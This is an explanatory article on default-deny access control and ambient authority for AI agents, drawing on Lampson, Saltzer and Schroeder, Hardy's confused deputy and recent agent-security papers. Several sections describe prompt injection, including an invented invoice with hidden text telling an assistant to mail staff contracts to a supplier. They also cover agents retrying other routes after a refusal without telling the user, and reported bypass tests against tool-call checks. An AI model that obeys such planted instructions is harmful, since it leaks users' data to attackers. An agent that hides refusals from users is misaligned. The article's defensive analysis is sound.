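# Default-deny access control without ambient authority in AI systems

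## How programs and AI agents come to hold permissions

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which files, devices and services. On most desktop and server systems, a program gets its permissions from the account of the person who starts it. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task, usually get theirs the same way. A default-deny system without ambient authority instead refuses every request that nobody has explicitly allowed (default denial) and lets no program use a permission merely because of the account it runs under (no ambient authority). These ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s. Their application to AI agents is recent, and it is still unclear how well they suit programs whose next step nobody knows in advance.

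Designers first built protection into computers to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, observed that the reasons for protection apply just as strongly to programs. A fault in one program should not spread to another, and a customer should be able to run a proprietary program without being able to read it. The paper also introduced the access matrix, the table that most later discussions start from.

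### The access matrix

A subject is whoever or whatever acts, for example a user account or a running program. An object is what the subject acts on, such as a file, a mailbox or another program. An operation is what the subject does to the object. A permission is a rule that allows one subject one operation on one object or class of objects. Lampson arranged permissions in an access matrix, with a row for each subject (his word is "domain") and a column for each object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small one with three users and three Unix files:

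| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | (nothing) |
| Bob | read | (nothing) | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

All three users may read /etc/passwd, the system's list of accounts. Alice and Carol may write to /u/markm/foo but not read it. Alice has no permission on /etc/motd, the message users see when they log in.

A real matrix has many cells, most of them empty, so systems store it by column or by row. A column stored with its object is an access-control list. The list for /etc/motd is "Bob: read; Carol: read", which makes it easy to find out who can access that file. A row stored with its subject is a capability list, and each entry in it is a capability. Alice's list is "/etc/passwd: read; /u/markm/foo: write", which makes it easy to find out what she can access.

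In principle, the two lists hold the same information, but Miller and colleagues argue that they differ once a system is running. One reason is that an access-control list has to name subjects, so whoever maintains it needs an up-to-date register of them. Programs start and stop all the time, while the set of user accounts changes slowly, so designers of these systems make the account the subject. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated each running program as a subject. When the account is the subject, a program has no row of its own in the matrix and uses the permissions in its user's row.

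The matrix also shows permissions at only one moment. It changes when someone entitled to do so grants a subject a permission, and Lampson wrote rules for these grants. The owner of an object may add any permission on it to any subject's row. A subject that does not own the object may pass on a permission only if the entry carries a "copy flag". Lampson added the flag because without it nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving away access to whatever it could reach.

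### Permission and authority

Alice may be able to learn what is in /etc/motd even if her cell for that file in the access matrix is empty. If Bob may read the file and may send Alice messages, he can send her the text without breaking a rule. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses a case like this to distinguish permission from authority. A subject's permissions are the operations it may itself perform on objects within its direct reach. Its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or by getting others to act for it. Alice therefore has authority to read /etc/motd through Bob, although she has no permission to read it.

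The matrix alone therefore doesn't determine authority, which depends on what Bob does as well as what he is permitted to do. The matrix does set an outer limit. If no chain of permissions connects Alice to the file, she can never read it. If a chain exists, she might be able to, depending on how the programs along it behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority. It distinguishes what a program can do currently from what it can do eventually. It also distinguishes limits that follow from the arrangement of permissions alone from limits that also take behaviour into account.

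A program's behaviour can narrow authority as well as widen it. If a program has permission to read every salary in a payroll file but its code reports only the total, its callers get authority to learn only that total. Miller and Shapiro regard such intermediary programs as a normal part of access control, and they criticise earlier formal work for assuming that every program is hostile and leaving out such intermediaries.

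### From the user's account to the program

Users routinely pass their permissions to the programs they run. When a Linux user types a command into a shell, the shell creates a new process (a running instance of a program), and the requested program loads into it. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the new process inherits copies of the shell's user and group IDs, which identify an account and the groups it belongs to. Loading a program doesn't change the real user ID, though some specially marked programs switch to another account's effective ID. When the process later tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses the process's IDs to decide whether to allow it.

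Windows achieves much the same result with a different mechanism, the access token. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that the system creates this token when a user logs on. The token holds the account's identity, groups and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. By default, the system checks that copy whenever the process tries to use a protected object.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the result with Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and key presses, and perhaps save to one file the player chooses. But it runs with all of the player's permissions, so it could search the player's email for something to sell while the operating system worked as designed.

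Some programs seem to need all of their user's authority. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The shell passes `cp` only the two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. Miller and Shapiro compare it with `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, which has the same effect. Here the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files. `cat` also runs with all the user's authority, but it needs only the two open files for this job. Programs on ordinary systems thus get permissions in two ways, from the account they run under and from other programs that pass them open objects.

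### From the program to the agent

A language model by itself produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email (Granados, 2026). An agent harness is ordinary software around the model that carries out such steps by turning the model's output into actions. To start an action, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

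Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. MCP began at Anthropic, which introduced it in 2024. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, as TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports. A program called an MCP server offers tools in a common format, and a client in the harness sends requests to it. The July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month. In that version's format, a call to read a file looks roughly like this, with the tool and the file invented and the identifying fields left out:

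```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/finance/march/invoice-1.pdf"}}}
```

These lines carry no permission. The path is a string, like the two strings the shell passes to `cp`, and whether the file opens depends on the account or credentials of the program that runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

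An agent on a user's own machine normally runs under the user's account. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the person using them. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a script, and the script may start another program, all with the same user ID. A harness can inspect a tool call before running it, but NVIDIA points out that once control passes to a subprocess, the harness cannot see or control what the subprocess does.

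A tool on a remote server can add a second set of permissions, those of the server itself. Guidance from the Agentic AI Foundation describes shared tool servers that use their own credentials to act for many callers. An agent's authority then includes whatever it can get such a server to do, just as Alice's authority includes reading whatever Bob will read to her.

So far an agent is in the same position as Solitaire, but Solitaire's programmers fixed its possible actions in code. An agent's user typically states a goal, and the agent picks the operations as it gathers information, a point Zhou and Zhang (2026) emphasise in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Two routes to the same goal may touch different files and send data to different services. The text the agent works from also mixes the user's instructions with tool output.

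Prompt injection exploits that mixture. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, calls this indirect form the primary threat to coding agents and lists places where attackers can hide instructions, including code repositories, project instruction files and the replies of MCP servers. The attacker needs no password or account because the agent already holds the permissions. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole set. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages may each be harmless alone, but together they could let an attacker send those files out.

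### Three invoices and a message to Dana

In an invented example, an assistant runs under a user's account that can read 40,000 files and send mail to 2,000 contacts. The user asks it to total three March invoices and mail the sum to Dana.

The task needs three files and one contact, but the account's row in the matrix lets the assistant read 40,000 files and mail 2,000 contacts. The assistant could therefore send one file to one person in 40,000 × 2,000 = 80 million ways, none of which the task requires, because Dana should receive only a sum. Suppose the supplier who wrote one of the invoices has added an instruction, in white type on a white page, to mail the staff contracts to the supplier's address. If the model follows it, the harness makes one call to read the contracts and one to send them. Both calls succeed if the contracts are among the 40,000 files and the supplier is among the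 2,000 contacts. The assistant could also send information to the wrong person without an attacker's involvement. If the contacts include two people called Dana, the account has permission to mail either one.

Zhou and Zhang describe a task grant as a user delegating part of their authority to an agent under stated conditions. The user's request resembles a small grant of this kind, but the file server and the mail server have no record of it. They check the account's permissions, which allow all of these actions.

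### The argument for explicit claims

The proposed remedy is to replace the account's open permissions with registered claims. A registered claim is a recorded grant that states who may do what to which object under which conditions. Someone entitled to give the permission enters it before the act. The argument that registered claims can replace open permissions has five premises.

1. The system refuses whatever nobody has registered. If no claim covers the staff contracts, the assistant cannot read them, whatever the model asks for.
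2. A registered permission takes effect only by explicit designation, never through identity alone. The assistant has to pick out the particular invoice and use the permission for that invoice. Running under the user's account opens nothing.
3. People can write the claims that a task needs. Someone can state which three files count as the March invoices, and which Dana is meant, before the assistant opens a file or sends a message.
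4. People will keep the claims narrow. After the tenth refusal in a morning, the user does not register one claim for the whole finance folder and every contact.
5. What remains possible within the claims is acceptable. The assistant can still add up the invoices wrongly, or copy a supplier's bank details into the message to Dana, and the people affected can live with that.

The premises can fail separately. A single claim covering all 40,000 files and all 2,000 contacts satisfies premise 1, since the system would still refuse anything outside it, but the assistant would have as much access as it did at the start. A system can satisfy premises 1 and 2 and still be useless for a task whose files nobody can list beforehand. Evidence on the first two premises comes mostly from existing operating systems and programming languages. Premises 3 and 4 depend on the tasks people give agents and on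 how people behave when software keeps refusing their requests. Premise 5 requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and someone who accepts the remaining risk for a message to Dana may reject it for a payment to the supplier.

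## Default denial: refusing whatever has not been allowed

Premise 1, default denial, is that the system refuses a request unless a valid grant covers it. A grant is valid if someone entitled to give it did so, nobody has revoked it, and it has not expired. It covers a request if the request's subject, operation and object all fall within its terms.

### The decision procedure

An agent's request is a tool call. The tool's name gives the operation, and the arguments usually identify the object. An enforcement point, a component outside the model that every request must pass, then allows or refuses the call. Its procedure can be short:

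```
decide(subject, tool, arguments, time):
    try:
        if tool is not in the register:
            return REFUSE                  # unknown tool
        for each prohibition:
            if it matches subject, tool and arguments:
                return REFUSE              # explicit prohibition
        for each grant of this tool to this subject:
            if the grant is still valid at this time
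               and the arguments are within its limits:
                return ALLOW
        return REFUSE                      # no grant covers the request
    on any error:
        return REFUSE                      # failed check
```

Suppose the assistant from the invoice example may read three March invoices until six this evening and may send mail to Dana. If it calls a tool for deleting files, the procedure refuses at the first test because the register doesn't contain that tool. If it requests an April invoice, the tool is in the register but no grant includes the file, so the procedure reaches the refusal after the loop. A request for a March invoice at seven reaches the same refusal because the grant has expired. If the register is damaged and the check crashes, the error branch refuses the request.

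Prohibitions are not strictly necessary, because the procedure already refuses anything without a grant, but they are useful for making exceptions to a broad grant, such as allowing access to the whole finance folder except payroll. In Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request needs at least one matching "permit" rule, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides it. AWS reports that it used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure denies by default, lets prohibitions override permissions and gives the same answer regardless of the order of the rules. The proof does not cover the rules people write, which can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same procedure for AgentCore, its platform for agents.

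Designs differ on how to handle errors. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) proposes ScopeGate, a check for agents' tool calls that refuses whenever anything goes wrong. Cedar instead skips any rule that produces an error, as a comment in its source code explains. This is safe for a permit rule, since skipping it can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a forbid rule can let a request through. Suppose one rule permits access to the finance folder and another forbids access to any file in it labeled "confidential". If a file has no label, the second rule may fail with an error, and Cedar would then allow access to the file. Cedar does list the failed rules alongside its decision, so a programmer can have the application refuse whenever that list is not empty.

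### Why refusal is the safer default

Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for default denial in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They list it among eight design principles as "fail-safe defaults" and credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They argue that people will give some objects in a large system too little thought, so denying access by default is safer.

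They also compare what happens when someone makes a mistake. If the user forgets to register the third invoice, the assistant cannot open it, so the user soon notices the missing allow rule and adds it. In a system that allows everything except what an administrator has listed, the administrator might forget to list the staff contracts. Ordinary work would continue, so the missing deny rule can go unnoticed for years, perhaps even after the wrong person reads the contracts.

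This argument applies to missing grants but not to grants that are too wide. A grant for the whole finance folder causes no refusals, so nothing draws attention to it. Users have a reason to widen a grant whenever a request is refused, but ordinary use almost never gives them a reason to narrow one. How often people respond to refusals by writing over-broad rules is an empirical question.

Saltzer and Schroeder also assumed that somebody would notice a refusal quickly. That is less certain with an agent, which may try another route after a refusal without reporting the refusal to the user. Mellafe Zuvic found that when a model calls a nonexistent tool in LlamaIndex, a popular framework for building agents, the framework returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security event. To keep the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder described, an agent system has to report refusals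 to a person as well as to the model.

### Checking every request

Default denial does little good if some requests are never checked. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permissions may have changed since.

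Agents make that last problem worse when their actions wait in queues. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats the order as already approved will submit it anyway. Shajari's design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, so an order approved under version 41 fails when the current version is 42. Shajari tested this against a simulated broker in a single domain, which shows that the mechanism can work but is little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Regardless of the test results, an enforcement point has to check a grant when the action takes effect, even if it also checked when the agent asked.

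An instruction in the model's prompt is not an enforcement point, because the model can ignore it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator puts a signed, expiring token in the prompt and tells the model that risky calls require it. Separately, the software that runs the tools refuses any risky call without a valid token. In an earlier test with a forged record in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call at least 99.4 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The outside check rejected every such call, which its design guarantees. The test measured what models attempt and did not cover a complete working system, but the gap between the models is a good reason to make the decision somewhere that does not depend on which model is running.

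The model must also be unable to change the rules. An injected instruction can change the account number in a proposed payment, but it cannot change ScopeGate's list of approved accounts, because the operator writes that list and the model cannot edit it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules and likewise bars the agent from changing policy or issuing approvals. The paper acknowledges that the check cannot enforce an unwritten requirement.

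### Where the check can sit

An enforcement point can sit at several places between the model and the objects it affects. Each place gives it different information.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | Tool names and arguments | What a program does after a tool has started it |
| Tool gateway, a separate program in front of the tools | Tool names and arguments from many agents | Tools that an agent reaches without the gateway |
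| Operating system | Files that a process opens and connections it makes | The purpose of a permitted connection |
| Network | Destinations and amounts of traffic | Local files, and the content of encrypted messages |

Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate gives the same protection inside the application, in a separate process beside it or in a central gateway, provided that every call with side effects passes through it. That condition is difficult to meet, and a harness cannot meet it once a tool starts a subprocess, as NVIDIA points out in its guidance. Shajari lists other places to put the check, including a queue worker and the system that holds the resource, and concludes that what matters is whether the check guards the point where the effect occurs.

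Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that rules should be enforced in the network, because an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably stop its own leaks. They put a small program, a "sidecar", beside each agent to intercept everything it sends, and a control system outside the agent's reach supplies the rules. They concede that although fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service, they cannot stop it from telling an approved one too much. For such cases they add a component that judges the context of each message, but they acknowledge that an attacker might mislead it by manipulating the context. The sidecar also cannot control what an outside service does with data it has received.

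An operator can combine checks in these places. A harness can check that a message goes to the right Dana, while the operating system stops a script from opening the staff contracts. Each needs to refuse by default, since a request that bypasses one may reach another.

### Networks that are off by default

The Internet has a similar problem because it lets any host (a connected computer) send traffic to any other, whether or not the recipient wants it. Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Off by Default!* that routers forward traffic from host A to host B only if B has declared that it will accept traffic from A. A host that only receives replies to its own requests would not need to declare anything.

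Routers can't store a separate list for every host on the Internet, so the proposal compresses the declarations into Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set that sometimes reports an absent item as present, but never the reverse. Legitimate traffic therefore always gets through, while some unwanted traffic travels further before a router closer to the destination drops it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the opposite kind of error, which wrongly refuses access. Ballani and colleagues accepted letting some unwanted traffic travel further so that the design could work at the scale of the Internet.

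A year earlier, Yaar, Perrig and Song had proposed in *SIFF* that a sender first obtain a token from the receiver. Routers check the token on each packet and give those packets priority, and the receiver can cut off the sender by declining to renew it. Packets without a token still travel, but at lower priority, so the rule is weaker than default denial. In *A DoS-limiting Network Architecture*, Yang, Wetherall and Anderson (2005) added a limit on quantity. A token in their design, TVA, allows a set number of bytes within a set time, such as 100 kilobytes in 10 seconds. They wanted the limit because receivers will sometimes approve the wrong sender. A public web server, for instance, cannot identify its visitors in advance, so they suggest that it approve every newcomer for a small amount of data and then cut off those who misbehave.

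Tran and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Each task would come with a narrow, revocable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The older proposals protect the receiver from unwanted traffic, so the receiver's consent is enough. That consent doesn't protect against an agent leaking data, because the receiver may want the data. In the invoice example, the supplier would accept the staff contracts, so the permission has to come from someone entitled to release them.

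### Whole tools and particular arguments

Suppose the user registers two grants for the invoice task, one for the "read file" tool and one for the "send mail" tool. The enforcement point will now refuse to delete a file or make a payment. But all 80 million combinations of file and recipient remain open. Limits on the arguments reduce that number:

| What the grants specify | Files | Recipients | Combinations |
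|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The two tools only | 40,000 | 2,000 | 80,000,000 |
| The tools and the recipient | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| The tools and the files | 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The tools, the files and the recipient | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With all the limits in place, the hidden instruction to send the contracts to the supplier fails because neither the file nor the recipient is allowed. The three remaining combinations would still let the assistant send Dana an entire invoice instead of just the total, and no limit on files and recipients would prevent that.

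*ToolFence* (2026) makes the same point about a payment tool, where the model can fill in any recipient once a rule allows the tool as a whole. It instead lets a rule require an argument to come from a particular field in the result of an earlier, named tool call. The user could then require that Dana's address come from the company directory, without typing the address into the grant.

Knowing that a value comes from a trusted place is not enough. The supplier's address is in the user's own contacts, yet the user never asked the assistant to write to the supplier. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 attacks of this type in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. A check that looked only at where each value came from let all 50 through. Their own system, IntentFlow, also compares the arguments with a record of what the user asked for, and let none through.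 A third check, modelled on an earlier defence called CaMeL, also blocked all 50 attacks but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Blocking every attack is not enough to recommend that check, because a user who lost about one legitimate task in three would probably look for a way to switch it off.

Some systems add a third outcome between allowing and refusing. The procedure in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) blocks a tool that is not in the plan for the task or is called before its turn, but only flags a call whose arguments are out of scope. Flagging is compatible with default denial only if the call waits until someone clears it, since otherwise the flag just records a call that went ahead without clearance.

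### What three agent frameworks do by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The audit examined specific versions of their public source code to find out what happens after a model produces a tool call and before the tool runs. In particular, it looked for code that checks the arguments' actual values and refuses the call if the check fails.

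All three limit which tools the model can use, but none checks the argument values by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually confirm that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Developers can add human approval to either, but they have to build it in themselves. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of allowed actions, and its account key can also be restricted. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may apply further checks.

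In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out against a mock payment system, but ScopeGate refused it because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also refuses unlisted tools, amounts outside a set range, and calls without a required idempotency key, an identifier that prevents the same payment from going through twice.

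The further tests were small. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and odd amounts. In a separate run of 40 rounds, a model acting as the attacker saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. It also allowed all 10 harmless calls in a control test, but ten calls are too few to show much about how often it would obstruct ordinary work. If they were a random sample, a true refusal rate as high as one in four would be consistent with this result. The designer of the check also wrote the 48 attempts. Their refusal shows that ScopeGate does what its design requires on those inputs, but a determined outsider might think of others.

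The early version of the prototype let through a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"). In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the limit lets NaN through. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit, so it refuses NaN. This bug shows why Saltzer and Schroeder advised applying their principle of fail-safe defaults inside the protection mechanism as well as to its outward behaviour.

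### When one grant covers too much

A tool server may add new tools after the user has approved it. If the user's grant covers every tool on the server, the enforcement point allows the new ones too, which technically complies with default denial. ScopeGate avoids this by requiring the operator to list each tool, so a new one stays blocked until someone adds it. A list of names doesn't help if the server changes what an existing tool does, for example by making "send mail" copy every message to another address. If a tool runs locally, the operator can tie the grant to a particular version of it. With a remote server, the operator usually cannot see which code is running and has to trust whoever maintains the server.

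Permission to run an interpreter, a program that executes code, causes a deeper problem. If a developer allows the assistant to run only Python, the assistant still gets the authority of the whole account, because the code it gives to Python can open any file and make any connection that the account allows. Limits on arguments help little, because the argument is itself a program and no general method can predict what every program will do. The developer could allow only scripts that someone has reviewed, but then the assistant could no longer write code to suit the task.

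Complete mediation requires a check on every access. Starting Python is one access, and each file that the code then opens is another, so a check only at the start leaves most accesses unchecked. A second enforcement point in the operating system or the network can refuse access to files and connections that no grant covers, whatever code the agent writes. Even then, trusted software outside the boundary may act on the agent's output with its own permissions, so the agent's authority can extend beyond what checks on its own requests allow.

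## Ambient authority: permission that comes with identity

Premise 2 is that a permission takes effect only when the requester explicitly designates it, never through identity alone. Most systems do not work this way. When a program opens a file on Unix, it supplies the file's name and whether the file is to be read or written. The kernel checks the account the program runs under, and the program never selects a permission. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a subject exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter.

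A subject's authority is ambient if its request would succeed with only a name and an operation, because the permission then comes from something other than the request.

### Two ways to read a file

Here are two ways for a script to read an invoice, in simplified form:

```
open("/finance/march/invoice-1.pdf", "read")
read(3)
```

The first line contains a name and an operation. Any process running under the same account could send the same string and get the same result, so the authority is ambient.

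In the second line, 3 is a file descriptor, a position in a table of open files that the kernel keeps for this one process. Position 3 is empty unless the process has opened something or another program has passed it an open file. In another process, the same number would refer to a different file or to nothing. Because the number identifies both the file and the permission to use it, this request does not rely on ambient authority.

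The test applies to single requests, not whole programs. In `cat < foo.txt`, `cat` doesn't use ambient authority when it reads the file the shell opened for it, but it could still use ambient authority by calling `open` on some other file. The earlier MCP call to `read_file` passes only a path, so by this test it relies on ambient authority.

The difference matters even without an attacker. *From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) gives the example of a user who calls a copy function with its two arguments in the wrong order. Because the user has permission to write to both files, the call overwrites the file they meant to copy. If the user could grant read-only permission for the source and write permission for the destination as part of the call, the reversed call would fail.

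### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the best-known failure of ambient authority. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy says he changed only inessential details.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users started it with the command `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive debugging output.
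2. The staff wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To permit this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
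5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler's programmers meant it to write the debugging output with the authority of the user who started it, and the statistics with the authority of its license. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name and the operation, so the compiler could not indicate which authority it was using, and the operating system accepted either. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

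Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but found no check that worked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to SYSX. A check for the name (SYSX)BILL would not protect the other sensitive files there, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He also pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the license, and that nobody could have noticed the problem without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

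Later retellings often give the compiler permission to write to the billing file itself, as Miller and colleagues do in a version they call simplified. In the original, the compiler did not need access to that file, so limiting its license to (SYSX)STAT would have protected the billing records. A user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, since the compiler had to be able to write there. Narrower permissions reduce what a confused deputy can damage, but they don't prevent the confusion.

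With capabilities, the compiler would hold one unforgeable reference to the statistics file and use it only for statistics. The user would pass a second reference for the debugging output. A user with no permission to write to (SYSX)BILL would have no reference to pass, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it. Each reference both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so the compiler would not need to check anything.

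### The browser as a deputy

Cross-site request forgery exploits the same problem on websites. When a user logs in to a bank's site, the site stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie with each later request to the bank. If the user then visits an attacker's page, a script there can submit a hidden transfer form to the bank with the attacker's account number filled in. The browser adds the cookie, and the bank makes the transfer. Schneier on Security's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* explains that sites typically verify only that a request came from an authorised user's browser, not that the user authorised it.

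The attacker's page supplied only a name (the bank's address) and an operation (the transfer), and the browser added the permission. Like Hardy's compiler, the browser acts for more than one party, since it holds the user's cookies and also runs code from every site the user visits.

The bank usually defends against this by putting an unguessable secret in the form on its own page and refusing any transfer request without it. The attacker's page cannot read the bank's page, so it cannot include the secret. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, because the cookie alone no longer authorises a transfer.

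The secret does not stop clickjacking, in which an attacker places the bank's real page, made transparent, over something harmless such as a game. When the user clicks on the game, the click lands on the bank's button. The browser fetched the bank's page by name and sent the cookie, so the form already contains the secret. Waterken proposes putting a secret in the page's address as well, so that an attacker who does not know it cannot load the page. The drawback is that anyone who sees the address in a forwarded email or a browser history also gets the authority.

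### Refusing by default is not enough

A system can have default denial without ambient authority, or the reverse, because default denial applies to requests that nobody has allowed, while ambient authority concerns where an allowed request's permission comes from.

| | The identity or surroundings of the requester supply the permission (ambient) | The requester must supply the permission (not ambient) |
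|---|---|---|
| **Refuses unless someone has allowed it** | Unix file permissions; Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks file and network access until the user allows it, then shares that access among all code in the process | KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system that Hardy worked on |
| **Allows unless someone has forbidden it** | The ordinary Internet, where any host can send traffic to any address | A public web server under TVA, which gives a token to every newcomer and cuts off those who misbehave |

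TVA shows that a system can require explicit permissions and still hand them out freely. By default, the network denies a packet without a token the treatment that a token brings, but the server gives a token to anybody who asks.

A product's name does not determine how it should be classified. Linux's "POSIX capabilities", based on a withdrawn draft of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, include one that lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. The process only has to name the file, so Miller and colleagues classify the mechanism as ambient. By contrast, they find no ambient authority in SPKI, where a subject must choose a signed certificate and present it with each request.

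The decision procedure given earlier for tool calls refuses by default but is also ambient. It receives a subject, a tool and some arguments, and searches all the subject's grants for one that fits. Suppose one assistant serves both Alice and Bob, and only Alice has given it access to the payroll file. If Bob asks for a figure from payroll, the assistant names the file, the procedure finds Alice's grant, and the read goes ahead. Bob gets information from Alice's file even though the procedure satisfies premise 1.

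To satisfy premise 2, the assistant would have to specify in each request which grant it is using. For a request on Bob's behalf, it would cite one of Bob's grants. None of them covers payroll, so the enforcement point would refuse the request. This works only if the assistant keeps track of which grant it received for which purpose. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until the door opens. A harness that retried a refused call with each of its grants in turn would bring back the confused deputy problem.

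### Is an agent a confused deputy?

In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread started by Miller (2026), Karp defined the term: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Taken literally, this includes harmless cases, such as a public library's server fetching whichever book a reader names. The harm comes when the person who designates the resource lacks the authority to use it. With that condition added, the argument that an agent reading untrusted text is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense has four premises.

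1. The agent has authority that the author of some of its input lacks. The assistant can read the staff contracts, while the supplier who wrote the invoice cannot.
2. That input can determine which objects the agent acts on. The hidden text in the invoice names the contracts and the supplier's address.
3. The agent's tool calls do not record who chose the object. A call to read the contracts looks the same whether the idea came from the user or the supplier.
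4. The enforcement point decides by the agent's account, so it allows the call.

If all four conditions hold, the supplier can use the user's authority without having any of its own. The first holds for almost any agent that reads email or web pages. The second depends on the model, because some models follow planted instructions much less often than others, but an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. The third holds for ordinary tool calls, and ToolFence and IntentFlow try to prevent it by tracking where arguments come from. The fourth holds wherever an agent runs under its user's account.

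Karp and colleagues described much the same situation in 2009, before language-model agents existed. They observed that a user typically runs someone else's program on data from a third party, who may have crafted the data to exploit a flaw in the program. Because the program holds all the user's rights, the third party may gain control of those rights.

An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler for two reasons. First, the compiler's code fixed the operation, so a user could choose only which file it wrote to. With an agent, text in an invoice can also suggest the operation, such as reading a file and mailing it to someone. Second, the compiler's programmers knew which authority each line of code should use, and could have specified it if the system had let them. An agent's model chooses the steps at run time, after reading the user's request and the supplier's text together, and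 it may misjudge whose purpose a step serves.

Removing ambient authority still helps, because an invoice can contain a file's name but not the user's permission to open it. If the assistant holds references only to three invoices and Dana's address, it cannot reach anything else that the hidden instruction names. If the task also requires the contracts, the model may use the wrong one of its legitimate permissions, which is a separate problem.

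In the same 2026 thread, Karp wrote that many of the people he works with on the safety of AI agents misunderstand the confused deputy. They treat it as a bug in the deputy and propose cleaning up its input or reducing its permissions. Neither would have solved Hardy's problem, because (SYSX)BILL was a valid file name and the compiler needed permission to write to (SYSX)STAT. Likewise, a user might legitimately type "send the staff contracts to this address", so a filter cannot reject it on its wording alone.

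### Are the two kinds of list equivalent?

Access-control lists and capability lists are the columns and rows of the same matrix, so it may seem that choosing one over the other cannot make a system safer.

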